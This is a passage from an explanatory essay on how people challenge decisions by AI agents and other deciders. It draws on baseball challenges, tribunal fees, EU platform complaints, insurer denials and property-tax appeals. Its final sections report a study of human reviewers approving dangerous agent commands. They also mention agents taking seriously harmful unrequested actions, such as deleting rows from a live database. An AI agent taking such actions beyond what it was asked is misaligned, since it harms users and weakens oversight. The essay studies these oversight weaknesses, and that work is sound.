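The same budget is useful when there are too many challenges to review. In the chatbot example, if it again removes a fifth of the justified challenges and half of the unjustified ones, 96 justified and 480 unjustified challenges remain. Staff can review only 500 of these 576, but those reviews now correct about 83 errors instead of 56.

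| | Challenges received | Justified | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few challenges, no budget | 136 | 40 | 40 |
| Few challenges, budget | 80 | 32 | 32 |
| Chatbots, no budget | 1,080 | 120 | 56 |
| Chatbots, budget | 576 | 96 | 83 |

When there are more challenges than staff can review, a limit on each party's challenges helps reviewers correct more errors if it removes a larger share of the unjustified challenges than of the justified ones. When staff can review every challenge, a limit can only reduce the number of errors they correct. A shop could therefore write the limit into its rules but apply it only in months when its staff can't review every challenge.

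### What carries over from baseball to AI agents

Nobody can measure whether a customer's third missing parcel was theft or fraud the way a machine can measure a challenged pitch in seconds. When a reviewer misjudges the kettle case, the customer loses a challenge as well as $80. If reviewers recognise only 70% of justified challenges, a customer who knows the agent was wrong still has only a 70% chance of winning, and customers with two challenges will sometimes lose both despite being right each time. A company should be confident that its reviewers are accurate before it penalises people for losing.

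The two teams also start with the same number of challenges and face the same umpire, while the shop and its customers are not evenly matched. The shop can review any decision it likes, so it doesn't need a challenge budget. One customer may be a small reseller who places 300 orders a year, and another may buy one kettle. If each gets two challenges, the reseller has far less protection per order.

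Unlike a baseball team, an AI agent can also get more challenges by opening more accounts. If every account comes with two challenges, an agent with 1,000 accounts has 2,000. To stop mass filing, the shop has to tie challenges to something hard to fake, such as a paid order or a verified payment card. A limit per order would still let everyone's assistant contest every order, so the shop would need to count failed challenges across all the orders that share a card.

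A budget also works better when people expect to need their challenges later. A game has about 146 calls that a player could in principle contest, so a saved challenge is likely to be useful. The kettle customer, whose account is closed, has no future at the shop and so nothing to save a challenge for. A fraudster who plans to move on to another shop is in the same position. A budget therefore restrains regular customers most, although they may be the ones the shop has least reason to suspect.

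Baseball's umpires may also have learned from the challenges, but an AI agent won't necessarily. *The Anatomy of a Missed Call*, from the fan site Called Third, counts about 10.9 wrong calls a game in 2025, before challenges existed. Lee and colleagues found that in 2026 umpires' calls moved closer to the automated zone than the trend of earlier seasons predicted. Umpires called strikes on pitches just outside the zone 33% to 51% less often than in 2015 to 2025, depending on the type of pitch. The league changed its definition of the zone in the same year, so the challenges can't account for all of the improvement. Still, an umpire who loses a challenge sees the correction on a screen in front of the crowd, while a reversal doesn't change the shop's agent unless somebody acts on it.

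### Fees at the UK's employment tribunals

Fees restrain even people who expect to bring only one challenge. From 2013 to 2017, workers in Great Britain had to pay to bring an employment tribunal claim, such as one for unpaid wages or unfair dismissal. These disputes were about human decisions. Taking a simple claim to a hearing cost £390, and most other claims cost £1,200. The government partly intended the fees to deter weak claims.

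The trade union UNISON took the government to court over the fees, and in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the order imposing them "effectively prevents access to justice" and was therefore unlawful. Claims had fallen by 66% to 70% over the long term, and low-value claims had fallen the most.

The share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees came in. If the fees had mainly deterred weak claims, it should have risen. The lawyers Salter and Bryden (2017), writing in the New Law Journal, also concluded that the statistics don't support the idea that fees weeded out weak claims. The success rate is an imperfect measure of how strong the claims were, because from 2014 workers had to contact a conciliation service before they could claim, and employers may have settled some of the strongest cases at that stage. But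 two-thirds of claims disappeared, and if most of those had been hopeless, the results should have shown some sign of it.

A flat fee deters small claims as well as weak ones. A worker who had to pay £390 to claim £500 in wages needed a 78% chance of winning to break even, or 44% if the employer was sure to repay the fee after losing. A worker who paid £1,200 to claim £20,000 needed only a 6% chance. The fees therefore deterred people with good claims to £500 while letting through people with poor claims to £20,000. The court similarly reasoned that no sensible person would pay £390 to pursue £500 without being virtually certain of winning and of getting the money.

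These thresholds also assume that the worker has £390 to spare. Somebody who has just lost a job may not, so a fee that an employer would barely notice can prevent them from bringing even a strong claim. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017), the court noted that Parliament gave employees these rights because employers have more economic power.

The court accepted that fees can be justified in principle, including to deter frivolous claims. It objected to fees that people couldn't reasonably afford or that made small claims pointless. A refundable deposit of a few pounds might have had quite different effects. But the episode is a warning to companies not to treat a fall in complaints after introducing a charge as proof that most complaints were baseless.

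### Suspensions for unfounded complaints

Another option is to let everyone complain for free and cut off those who abuse the process. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, lets users complain at no cost about decisions such as removing a post. Under Article 23, platforms must warn people who frequently make "manifestly unfounded" complaints, and then stop processing their complaints for a reasonable period.

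This is an appealing way to curb mass filing. A person who complains once or twice a year will never reach the limit, and an AI agent that files hundreds of baseless complaints should reach it quickly. It also gives honest people no reason to hoard their challenges, as long as they trust the platform to tell an unsuccessful complaint from an abusive one.

How platforms use this power is less reassuring. They must report how many users they suspend for misuse, and the first reports in a common format came out in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the figures for the largest platforms, which reported 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in the second half of 2025. YouTube accounted for 1,516,915 of these, or 92%.

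YouTube handled about 7 million complaints in that period and issued roughly one suspension for every 4.6 complaints. The other platforms together handled far more complaints but issued about 137,000 suspensions. YouTube may attract an unusual number of abusive complaints, or it may define "manifestly unfounded" much more broadly. The totals fit either explanation, so an outsider would need to check a random sample of the suspended users' complaints to see how many had merit.

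The main weakness of suspensions is that the company rejecting the complaints also decides who has complained too often. Suppose a user makes three justified complaints, and three rejections lead to a suspension. If reviewers recognise 90% of justified complaints, the user has a 0.1% chance of suspension. If they recognise only 30%, the chance is 34%. Bad reviewing therefore silences some of the people who could have exposed it. YouTube reversed its original decision in 9.6% of the complaints it ruled on. That is a low share for a large platform, but it could mean either that its reviewers miss justified complaints or that its original decisions are good.

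A fixed limit has a similar weakness, but its terms are public. A customer with two challenges knows how many are left and what will use them up, while a user who risks suspension has to guess what the platform will regard as manifestly unfounded. Cautious users may therefore make fewer challenges than the platform would accept. A platform could reduce this uncertainty by publishing its criteria and having someone independent confirm each suspension.

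### Budgets scaled to stakes or need

A company can avoid some of these problems by varying the limit, most simply by exempting serious decisions. The shop could let any customer contest a closed account without using up a challenge, since closures are fairly rare and do a lot of damage, and apply the limit only to refunds and vouchers. A person who had used both challenges on broken mugs could still have an account closure reviewed.

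Deposits can vary with the amount in dispute. A flat $50 deposit, much like the tribunal fees, makes an $80 refusal worth contesting only if the customer is at least 38% sure of winning, while a $1,000 refusal is worth contesting at 5%. If the deposit is a tenth of the amount, the threshold is always 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%.

The deposit can also be set so that customers bring only the challenges worth reviewing. Under the escalation formula, a $7.50 review of an $80 refusal is worthwhile if the customer has at least a 9.4% chance of being right. A deposit of about $8.30 would lead the customer to apply that threshold, because 8.30 / 88.30 is 9.4%. This calculation assumes that customers can judge their own chances, that they care only about the money, and that reviewers get every case right. The first assumption is doubtful even for professional ballplayers. And a customer who believes the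 shop has just kept $80 unfairly may not want to give it another $8, so an independent body would have to hold the deposit.

Budgets can grow with use. The reseller with 300 orders might get one failed challenge for every 20 orders, or 15 a year, while everybody else would get at least two. This would give frequent buyers fair protection without letting a new account file hundreds of challenges.

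Budgets can also favour people who find challenges harder to win or use. Sheehan wants baseball to give batters more challenges than fielders, perhaps by making a team's first wrong challenge by a batter free. Batters win less often than catchers and leave more wrong calls unchallenged. They also share their team's two challenges with the catcher, so each failure by a batter leaves one fewer for the catcher. The shop could likewise forgive every customer's first failure. An occasional customer could then contest a refusal without worrying about the odds of winning, and a mass filer would gain only one extra challenge for each payment card.

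When an AI agent acts for many people, a shared budget of challenges can leave out those with small claims. Suppose a claims service represents 1,000 of the shop's customers, and the shop allows the service 50 failed challenges a month. The service will gain most by using them on large refunds, and it may never challenge a decision about an $80 kettle. If each customer has a separate budget, the service can't use one customer's challenges on another's claim, but the shop has to accept more challenges in total.

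Giving people more challenges does little for those who don't use the ones they have. The newsletter Pebble Hunting describes how Turang, a batter for the Milwaukee Brewers, let a called strike stand when being 30% sure it was wrong would have justified a challenge, and struck out two pitches later. Two months later, Turang still hadn't challenged a pitch.

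## Whether the people who were wronged are the ones who challenge

If wronged people are as reluctant to challenge as Turang, a right to challenge will leave most errors uncorrected.

Companies seldom know how many of the people wronged by a decision challenge it. They usually know the reversal rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that reviewers overturn. Even if reviewers are always right, this rate doesn't measure how often companies get decisions wrong, because it also depends on who challenges.

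Suppose a company gets 5% of its decisions wrong. If wronged people are twice as likely to challenge as everyone else, reviewers will change about 10% of the challenged decisions. If wronged people are 12 times as likely, reviewers will change 39%, even though the company is just as accurate.

The reversal rate also doesn't show how many errors remain. If one in ten wronged people challenges the decision, nine errors go uncorrected for each one that is fixed, whether the reversal rate is 10% or 90%.

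### When only wronged people appeal

In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, the legal economist Shavell (1995) makes a respectable argument that the people who were wronged will be the ones who challenge. He starts from the fact that people who lose a case often know whether the court made a mistake. An appeals process uses that knowledge, and because the higher court hears only the cases that losers bring, it may cost society less than making every trial more accurate. This also explains why the law lets the loser start an appeal instead of leaving the higher court to pick cases.

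The argument needs a condition, which Shavell's *Reply to a Comment* (1996) states compactly. Let R_e be what a person can expect to gain from an appeal if the first decision was an error, R_n the expected gain if it was not, and c the cost of appealing. Only wronged people will appeal if

R_e > c > R_n

Suppose a wronged customer has a 90% chance of recovering $80 for the kettle, so R_e is $72, while a customer the shop rightly refused has a 20% chance, so R_n is $16. If complaining takes $30 worth of trouble, only the wronged customer complains. If a chatbot cuts the trouble to $2, both complain, but adding a $20 fee brings the total to $22, and again only the wronged customer complains. If complaining takes $100 worth of trouble, neither complains, but if the shop pays people $50 to complain, the wronged customer will and the other won't. Shavell points out that some fee or subsidy will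 always separate the two as long as R_e is larger than R_n.

In this idealised world, appeals would be rare because errors were rare, and nearly all appeals would succeed. A company with few appeals and a high reversal rate could therefore have an excellent process.

Shavell recognised that imperfect information and differences between litigants complicate this. A wronged customer who receives a confidently worded letter about abuse may put the chance of winning at 25%. At those odds, a complaint is worth $20, less than the $30 it costs. A customer the shop was right to refuse may feel sure of winning and complain.

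Differences in the effort a complaint takes are harder to fix. One customer needs $10 worth of effort to write a complaint, while another, who works two jobs and struggles with written English, needs $90 worth. The shop needs a fee of more than $6 to discourage the first from making unjustified complaints and a subsidy of more than $18 to encourage the second to make justified ones, so it cannot do both by setting the same price for everyone.

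Schwartz (1995) argues in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* that if only wronged people appeal, a judge who knows this can reverse every appealed decision without reading the file. Once people notice, everyone appeals, and an appeal is no longer evidence that someone was wronged. Shavell answers that judges should decide based on what happened at trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself, and that a judge who cited the appeal as a reason for the ruling would look improper. Schwartz doubts that a rational judge would follow this rule.

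A shop's refunds desk may lack the colleagues and traditions that restrain appeal judges. If reviewers find that nine complaints in ten are justified, the cheapest policy is to pay everyone who complains. The shop then stops checking who was wronged, and only customers who persist get their money back. A very high reversal rate can be a sign of this.

Schwartz also objects that Shavell lets losers choose whether to appeal but takes the cases that reach the first court as given. A shop whose agent made better first decisions might attract fewer false claims, and a comparison that holds claims fixed would miss that benefit.

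The effort of complaining also limits how far the threat of a challenge can discipline a deployer. Shavell (2006), in *Appeals Adjudicator Incentives*, models a decision-maker who gains by departing from the correct decision, but departs only slightly so that an appeal isn't worth bringing. By the same logic, if a complaint takes $30 worth of effort, a shop could underpay 1,000 refunds by $25 each and keep $25,000 without provoking any complaints.

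### Complaints to online platforms in the EU

When a user complains about a removed post or a suspended account under the EU's Digital Services Act, the platform reviews its own decision. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have challenged 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and platforms reversed 30% of them. Platforms make these decisions with a mix of software and staff, and few if any resemble an agent's refund decision.

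By Maynard's count, the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39% of the complaints whose outcome they disclosed for the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million). The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) explains that earlier reports used different formats and categories, so the two-year total combines figures that may not be comparable. The change from 30% to 39% therefore doesn't show that platforms became less accurate.

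| Service | Complaints, second half of 2025 | Share fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |

SHEIN reversed nine in ten of the decisions that someone disputed, which doesn't mean that nine in ten of all its decisions were wrong. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a self-graded error rate, but sellers may complain mostly about decisions that were wrong. A seller whose product is removed loses income and can often prove that the listing was fine. A marketplace may also restore a listing because the seller has corrected it, even if the original decision was right.

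Complaints are rare, at roughly 1.7% of platforms' decisions. Platforms must send a statement of reasons to a public database whenever they restrict content or an account, and in August 2026 the European Commission's database page counted 3.71 billion statements over the previous 180 days. Platforms received about 63 million complaints in the second half of 2025, including Google Search's.

That percentage indicates only the order of magnitude, because the two counts come from different half-years and the database includes smaller platforms. Some complaints also concern a platform's refusal to remove something, which produces no statement of reasons.

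The average also hides large differences. Maynard notes in *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023* that a few marketplaces dominate the database and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month. At even 200 million a month, its 2.3 million complaints would be less than 0.2% of its removals. If only 1% of the other removals were wrong, about 12 million errors would remain unchallenged, compared with the 2 million that complaints corrected. The true error rate among unchallenged removals could be well below or well above 1%, and it can't be determined from the complaints or their outcomes.

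### Disputes that go to an outside body

A user who loses an internal complaint can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, roughly one for every 1,800 complaints that platforms had rejected. The bodies decided 7,770, and 85.5% of those decisions went against the platform.

Most of the decisions covered by Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* don't show whether platforms' own reviewers were right. The centre, which handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller platforms, made 10,285 decisions in that year. In 7,378 of them (72%), the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre found for the user by default. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

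The centre decided against the platforms in 88% of cases, counting defaults, but it examined the content in only 28%. Depending on how the default cases would have turned out, the platforms could have been wrong in anywhere from 17% to 88% of the centre's disputes. The 85.5% figure, which covers all the outside bodies, doesn't separate defaults either.

The platforms therefore add a second layer of selection to the one that users create, most clearly in disputes about account suspensions. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind but had reviewed the content in fewer than 150 by the end of March 2026. It says that platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content, and sometimes told it they couldn't locate it. The centre disagreed with the platform in about a third of the disputes where it reviewed the content. That share is too low an estimate for the unreviewed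 disputes if platforms sent the cases they expected to win, but it may be about right if they sent whatever they could find.

The 59% also comes mostly from disputes in which people wanted more content removed. Of the eligible disputes, 44% were from users or organisations trying to recover an account, 39% from those who wanted the platform to take down someone else's content, and 16% from those trying to restore a post. But platforms supplied content far more often when the dispute was about material they had left up, so these disputes account for over 2,100 of the roughly 2,900 decisions the centre reviewed. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63% of these disputes, compared with 52% of those in which the platform had removed the user's own post.

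Organisations brought many of the requests for removal. Three civil society groups from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes, nearly all about hate speech, and won 68% of them. These groups know the platforms' rules and choose examples to document a pattern, so their success rate is weak evidence about the posts they didn't pick. Their work shows that someone other than the person harmed can bring a challenge. A Roma family may never see a post that insults them, but an organisation that watches for such posts can challenge it on their behalf.

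Winning may not help much, because the centre's decisions don't bind the platforms. It knew of only a handful of cases in which a platform had acted on the three groups' successful disputes. Decisions took 65 days on average, and the centre complains that platforms do too little to tell users that outside bodies exist. A user who weighs c against R_e therefore has good reason not to challenge a decision, however bad it was.

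### Denials of medical care

A refusal by an American health insurer can delay chemotherapy or a hospital stay. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance that replaces the government's own Medicare coverage for older and disabled people. Nearly all their members need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before some kinds of treatment. If the insurer refuses, the patient or their doctor can appeal to the insurer.

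The health policy organisation KFF analysed insurers' returns to the government for 2024. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered. On those figures, roughly 470,000 appeals led to about 380,000 reversals, and nobody appealed the other 3.6 million denials.

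Among insurers, the share of denials that were appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly runs its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser overturned 51.0% of the denials it reconsidered, and Centene overturned 95.5% of its own.

A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer misjudged the evidence it had. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked required documents, which the doctor then supplied on appeal. Similarly, the shop's agent in the kettle case may have judged the order history sensibly and still been wrong about the customer. To the patient, the denial was a mistake either way, but the remedies differ. An insurer that misreads complete files needs better reviewers or software, while one that receives incomplete files could ask for the missing documents before refusing.

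KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) examined 2025 figures that the largest insurers had to publish for the first time. In Medicare Advantage, these insurers denied 12% of standard requests and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, which is the number that matters most here. An insurer that reports no successful appeals may therefore have rejected every appeal or received none. The 67% can't be compared with the earlier 80.7% to show a trend, because the newer figure covers fewer insurers and excludes urgent requests.

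The same reports show that the reversal rate depends partly on who checks the reviewer. Insurers overturned only 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. The health department's inspector general, cited by KFF, has suggested that insurers examine Medicare Advantage appeals more closely because of this. Part of the gap between Medicare Advantage's 67% and the marketplace's 43% may therefore come from more careful reviewing rather than worse denials.

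KFF thinks AI and electronic systems partly explain why the median answer now takes about a day, but insurers don't have to report how many of these denials an automated tool made or recommended, so the number is unclear. The figures are good evidence of how seldom people appeal a refusal, but not of whether automated refusals are wrong more often than human ones or whether people contest them more.

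### Property-tax appeals in Cook County

Platform and insurance data include no independent measure of who was wronged. Property tax data come closer, because a home's sale price can be compared with the value the tax office assigned to it. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studies Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county had long assessed cheap homes at a higher fraction of their market value than expensive ones, so their owners paid tax at a higher effective rate. In 2021, it began valuing Chicago homes with a machine-learning model that used much more detailed information about location. The model isn't an agent, but anyone who thinks a home's valuation is too high can appeal, first to the assessor's office and then to a Board of Review.

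Liu examined 3.7 million annual assessments of residential properties from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed 13.4% of them to the assessor, and half of those who appealed ended up with a lower value. When one home was assessed at 2.7 times the value of another of a similar type in the same township and year, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal and, after appealing, 23 points more likely to win a reduction. Expert help doesn't obviously explain this, since owners of expensive homes who appealed weren't clearly more likely to have hired a representative.

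Shavell's condition explains at least part of the difference in who appeals. At Chicago's average tax rate of 1.69%, a 5% cut in value saves the owner of a $200,000 home $169 a year and the owner of a $543,000 home $459. If the paperwork takes about as long for both, the second owner has much more reason to appeal, even though the two homes are over-assessed by the same proportion.

Neighbourhoods with larger Black and Hispanic populations had a different pattern. For homes with the same assessed value, the probability of an appeal was 5.4 percentage points lower in an area where all residents were Black or Hispanic than in an area where none were. But owners who did appeal were 7.7 points more likely to win. Liu suggests that these owners appeal when the over-assessment is especially noticeable. If so, a group's high success rate may be a sign that its members find appealing difficult and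 attempt it only with a very strong case, rather than a sign that the process serves them well.

Cheaper homes tended to have the most inflated assessments, and their owners were the least likely to appeal and to win, which is a problem for anyone who relies on appeals to correct over-assessment. This doesn't prove that any particular owner who didn't appeal was over-assessed, and Liu acknowledges that the appeals analysis doesn't measure over-assessment among those owners. Noisy sale prices can also make assessments look more unfair to owners of cheap homes than they are.

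These lopsided appeals did not undo the benefits of the fairer model. Liu measures fairness by a slope, which shows how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as homes become more expensive. A slope of zero is fair, and a negative slope means that owners of cheap homes pay too much of the tax. The new model raised Chicago's slope from −0.430 by 0.216, removing about half of the unfairness. The improvement was 0.219 after appeals to the assessor and 0.216 after appeals to the Board of Review.

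Appeals changed too few values, and by too little, to correct the old system's unfairness. In the sample of homes that sold, the two stages together changed about 15% of the values and lowered the average by 1.2%. In 2020, Chicago's slope, which measures the tilt against lower-priced homes, was −0.430 before appeals and −0.433 after both stages. Homeowners had two separate chances to dispute a value, but the tilt remained until the county replaced the model.

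The estimates come from comparing only three regions, and the new model brought no comparable gain in the suburbs when it reached them in 2022 and 2023, so the size of Chicago's improvement is less certain than the precise figures imply. But appeals failed to change the slope at both stages, before and after the reform. If an AI agent's errors fall mainly on people who seldom complain, a deployer shouldn't expect an appeals desk to even them out.

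### Hidden errors or well-chosen appeals

When appeals are rare and most succeed, the company may be leaving many errors uncorrected, or the people with good cases may be the ones who appeal. The Medicare Advantage figures fit either explanation. In the table below, a denial counts as wrong if the insurer would have overturned it on appeal. Every row gives the same 11.5% appeal rate and 80.7% reversal rate.

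| Share of denials that were wrong | Share of wronged patients who appealed | Share of rightly refused patients who appealed | Wrong denials never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% | 30,000 |
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% | 850,000 |
| 50% | 19% | 4.4% | 1.7 million |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 2.9 million |

The top row describes a process that works almost perfectly, but it requires 93% of wronged patients to appeal. That is very hard to believe of people who are ill, when professional ballplayers leave most wrong calls unchallenged even with a challenge available. The bottom row is also hard to believe, because it assumes that patients and doctors cannot tell at all which denials are wrong. The truth probably lies in between, and most of that range is bad for patients. Unless more than half of those wronged appealed, more errors stood than were corrected on appeal.

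The trend over time also suggests that some wrong denials go unchallenged. Patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024, and insurers overturned more than eight in ten appealed denials in every year between. If nearly everyone with a good case had appealed in 2019, the additional appeals should have been weaker and the success rate should have dropped. This evidence is only suggestive, because the mix of treatments and denials may also have changed.

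Some figures suggest that people appeal their best cases first. In traditional Medicare in 2022, people appealed 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while they appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But the pattern isn't general, since Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate and the lowest reversal rate among the Medicare Advantage insurers.

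Resolving this would take data on decisions that nobody challenged, not more statistics about complaints. The most direct source, still missing, is a random audit of those decisions. Sale prices serve a similar purpose for property tax, and other fields may have something comparable. For example, a parcel company's scans could show which refused refunds were for parcels that never arrived.

Companies could also publish the reason for each reversal, separating those based on new evidence from those based on a different judgement of the same file. According to KFF, the government is piloting the collection of more detailed Medicare Advantage data on each type of service and expects to extend this to all plans in 2027. The data would at least show whether the high reversal rate comes from a few treatments with confusing paperwork.

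A deployer with its own appeals desk can also run an inexpensive experiment. Suppose a shop sends 2,000 refused customers its ordinary letter and another 2,000, chosen at random, a letter with a button that files a challenge in one click. In the first group, 60 customers challenge and 36 win. In the second, 160 challenge and 76 win. The button produced 100 extra challenges, 40 of them justified, so many wronged customers who got the ordinary letter were not challenging. If only two of the extra 100 had succeeded, nearly everyone with a good case who could be persuaded to complain would already have been doing so with the ordinary letter.

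The reversal rate would mislead the shop, as with challenge budgets, because it falls from 60% to 48% while the button more than doubles the number of errors corrected. The experiment would also miss wronged customers who ignore even the one-click letter.

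## Whether human reviewers catch the errors put in front of them

A customer who challenges a refusal gains nothing if the reviewer reads the same order history as the agent and reaches the same decision. Most of the shop's figures so far were calculated as if reviewers recognise every wrong decision they see. If reviewers miss some, the value of a trigger also depends on how good the review is.

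At the invented rates used so far, a reviewer who catches every error recovers an average of about $23.50 per challenged refusal, and each review costs $7.50. If the reviewer catches less than about 32% of the errors, review costs more than it recovers.

The trigger also affects how well reviewers catch errors. People who complain tell the reviewer what may be wrong and often provide new evidence. Someone checking a randomly drawn decision doesn't have that help and knows that the agent is nearly always right. When the system escalates a case, it may include a proposed answer that the reviewer can accept in one click. The most direct evidence about AI agents is discouraging, and it concerns people who approve one proposed action after another.

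### One dangerous command

For an experiment it published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and approved or refused commands in response to permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the command did not run even if they did.

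Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Auto mode, the automated check that can replace these prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how often people caught what the machine missed. The check allowed 116 dangerous commands, and testers refused 6 of them, about 5%. If human and machine mistakes were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16. Adding human approval of every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to only 943.

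Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed the same throughout. Some of that fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may work faster and less carefully than others.

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. That alone doesn't mean they review carelessly, because most commands are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The experiment is better evidence because the right answer was known in advance.

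Users behave quite differently when Claude Code shows them a plan, and they reject 39% of these plans. A user may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors people catch. But it suggests that people pay attention when an agent asks them about a whole piece of work.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. An AI model graded how serious any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

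### How far the result applies to a complaints desk

Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product that came out ahead. The experiment also measured only one kind of mistake, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%, though nobody could work that way. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care. Willison, who wanted independent confirmation of Anthropic's other security results, readily accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe.

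The testers in the experiment were there to write code, and each prompt interrupted them. A reviewer at the shop's refunds desk has fifteen minutes set aside to review the case and starts with a customer's account of what went wrong. The experiment did not measure how people handle written objections, so it does not show that reviewers miss 86% of justified complaints.

The result applies much better to staff who approve an agent's proposed refusals one after another. In the earlier example, the system escalated 500 doubtful decisions, 160 of them wrong. If the shop's staff worked through these by clicking approval buttons and caught errors at the testers' average rate, they would correct about 22. At the rate for long sessions, they would correct 8. The escalation threshold would lose most of its advantage even though it picked the same cases.

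### Fatigue and deference

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention as one request follows another, explains part of the testers' poor performance. With each harmless prompt, users learn to assume that approving is safe, while reading carefully takes time. At 20 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take more than half an hour to read, and Anthropic says developers may face dozens or hundreds.

Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point skipped permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. A rule that sends too many actions to a person for review can therefore lead that person to turn review off and see none of them.

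But fatigue can't explain most of the misses. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. They were absorbed in another task and had no particular reason to expect trouble.

Even a rested, attentive reviewer can make mistakes by deferring to the machine's answer. A 2010 research review by Parasuraman and Manzey, discussed in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. It also found that both experts and novices follow wrong automated advice, and that training doesn't reliably prevent this.

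In the kettle case, the reviewer might check the agent's explanation by counting the missing parcels, find three, and uphold the refusal. The explanation was accurate, but it would have led the reviewer to the order history when the missing fact was about the porch.

A customer's complaint makes the reviewer less likely to simply accept the agent's decision, because it offers a competing explanation. In a random audit there is no complaint, so the reviewer has only the agent's version unless somebody contacts the customer. When the agent escalates a case, the effect depends on what it writes. The reviewer is more likely to investigate if the agent writes that it is unsure whether the customer is honest, and more likely to simply approve its decision if it writes "recommended decision: refuse".

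The shop could limit deference by having reviewers read the evidence and record a provisional decision before they see the agent's. To test whether this is worth doing, it could randomly split similar cases between reviewers who see the agent's decision first and reviewers who see it last. If the first group reverses 15% of decisions and the second reverses 25%, the agent's decision is clearly influencing reviewers. The shop would still need to investigate some cases more thoroughly to learn which group was right, since the second group might be overturning good decisions.

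### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People are more likely to miss something when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in a simplified version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

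One reason is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. Follow-up experiments that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007 showed that they also demand more evidence before saying a tool is there, even though they can still tell a tool from a hairbrush. A refund reviewer could likewise notice an odd detail whether errors are rare or common, but treat it as a sign of error only when they are common.

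The share of reviewed decisions that contain errors varies widely among the shop's triggers. The table below shows how many errors reviewers would catch under each trigger if they missed errors at the rates found in the baggage experiment. Where a trigger's error share falls between the rates tested, which were five or ten times apart, the figure assumes that the miss rate changes evenly between them.

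| How the shop chose the cases | Cases reviewed | Wrong decisions among them | Share of errors missed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 500 | 20 (4%) | 22% | 16 |
| Challenges | 136 | 40 (29%) | 10% | 36 |
| Challenges under a budget | 80 | 32 (40%) | 8% | 29 |
| Escalation of doubtful cases | 500 | 160 (32%) | 9% | 145 |

Reading a case file differs a lot from searching an image, so only the direction of the effect is likely to carry over. Reviewers' actual miss rates could be far higher. The testers missed 86% of dangerous commands, while even the rarest tools in the baggage experiment were missed only 30% of the time. Unlike the people in the baggage experiment, who were told to look for tools, the testers had not been told to look for danger.

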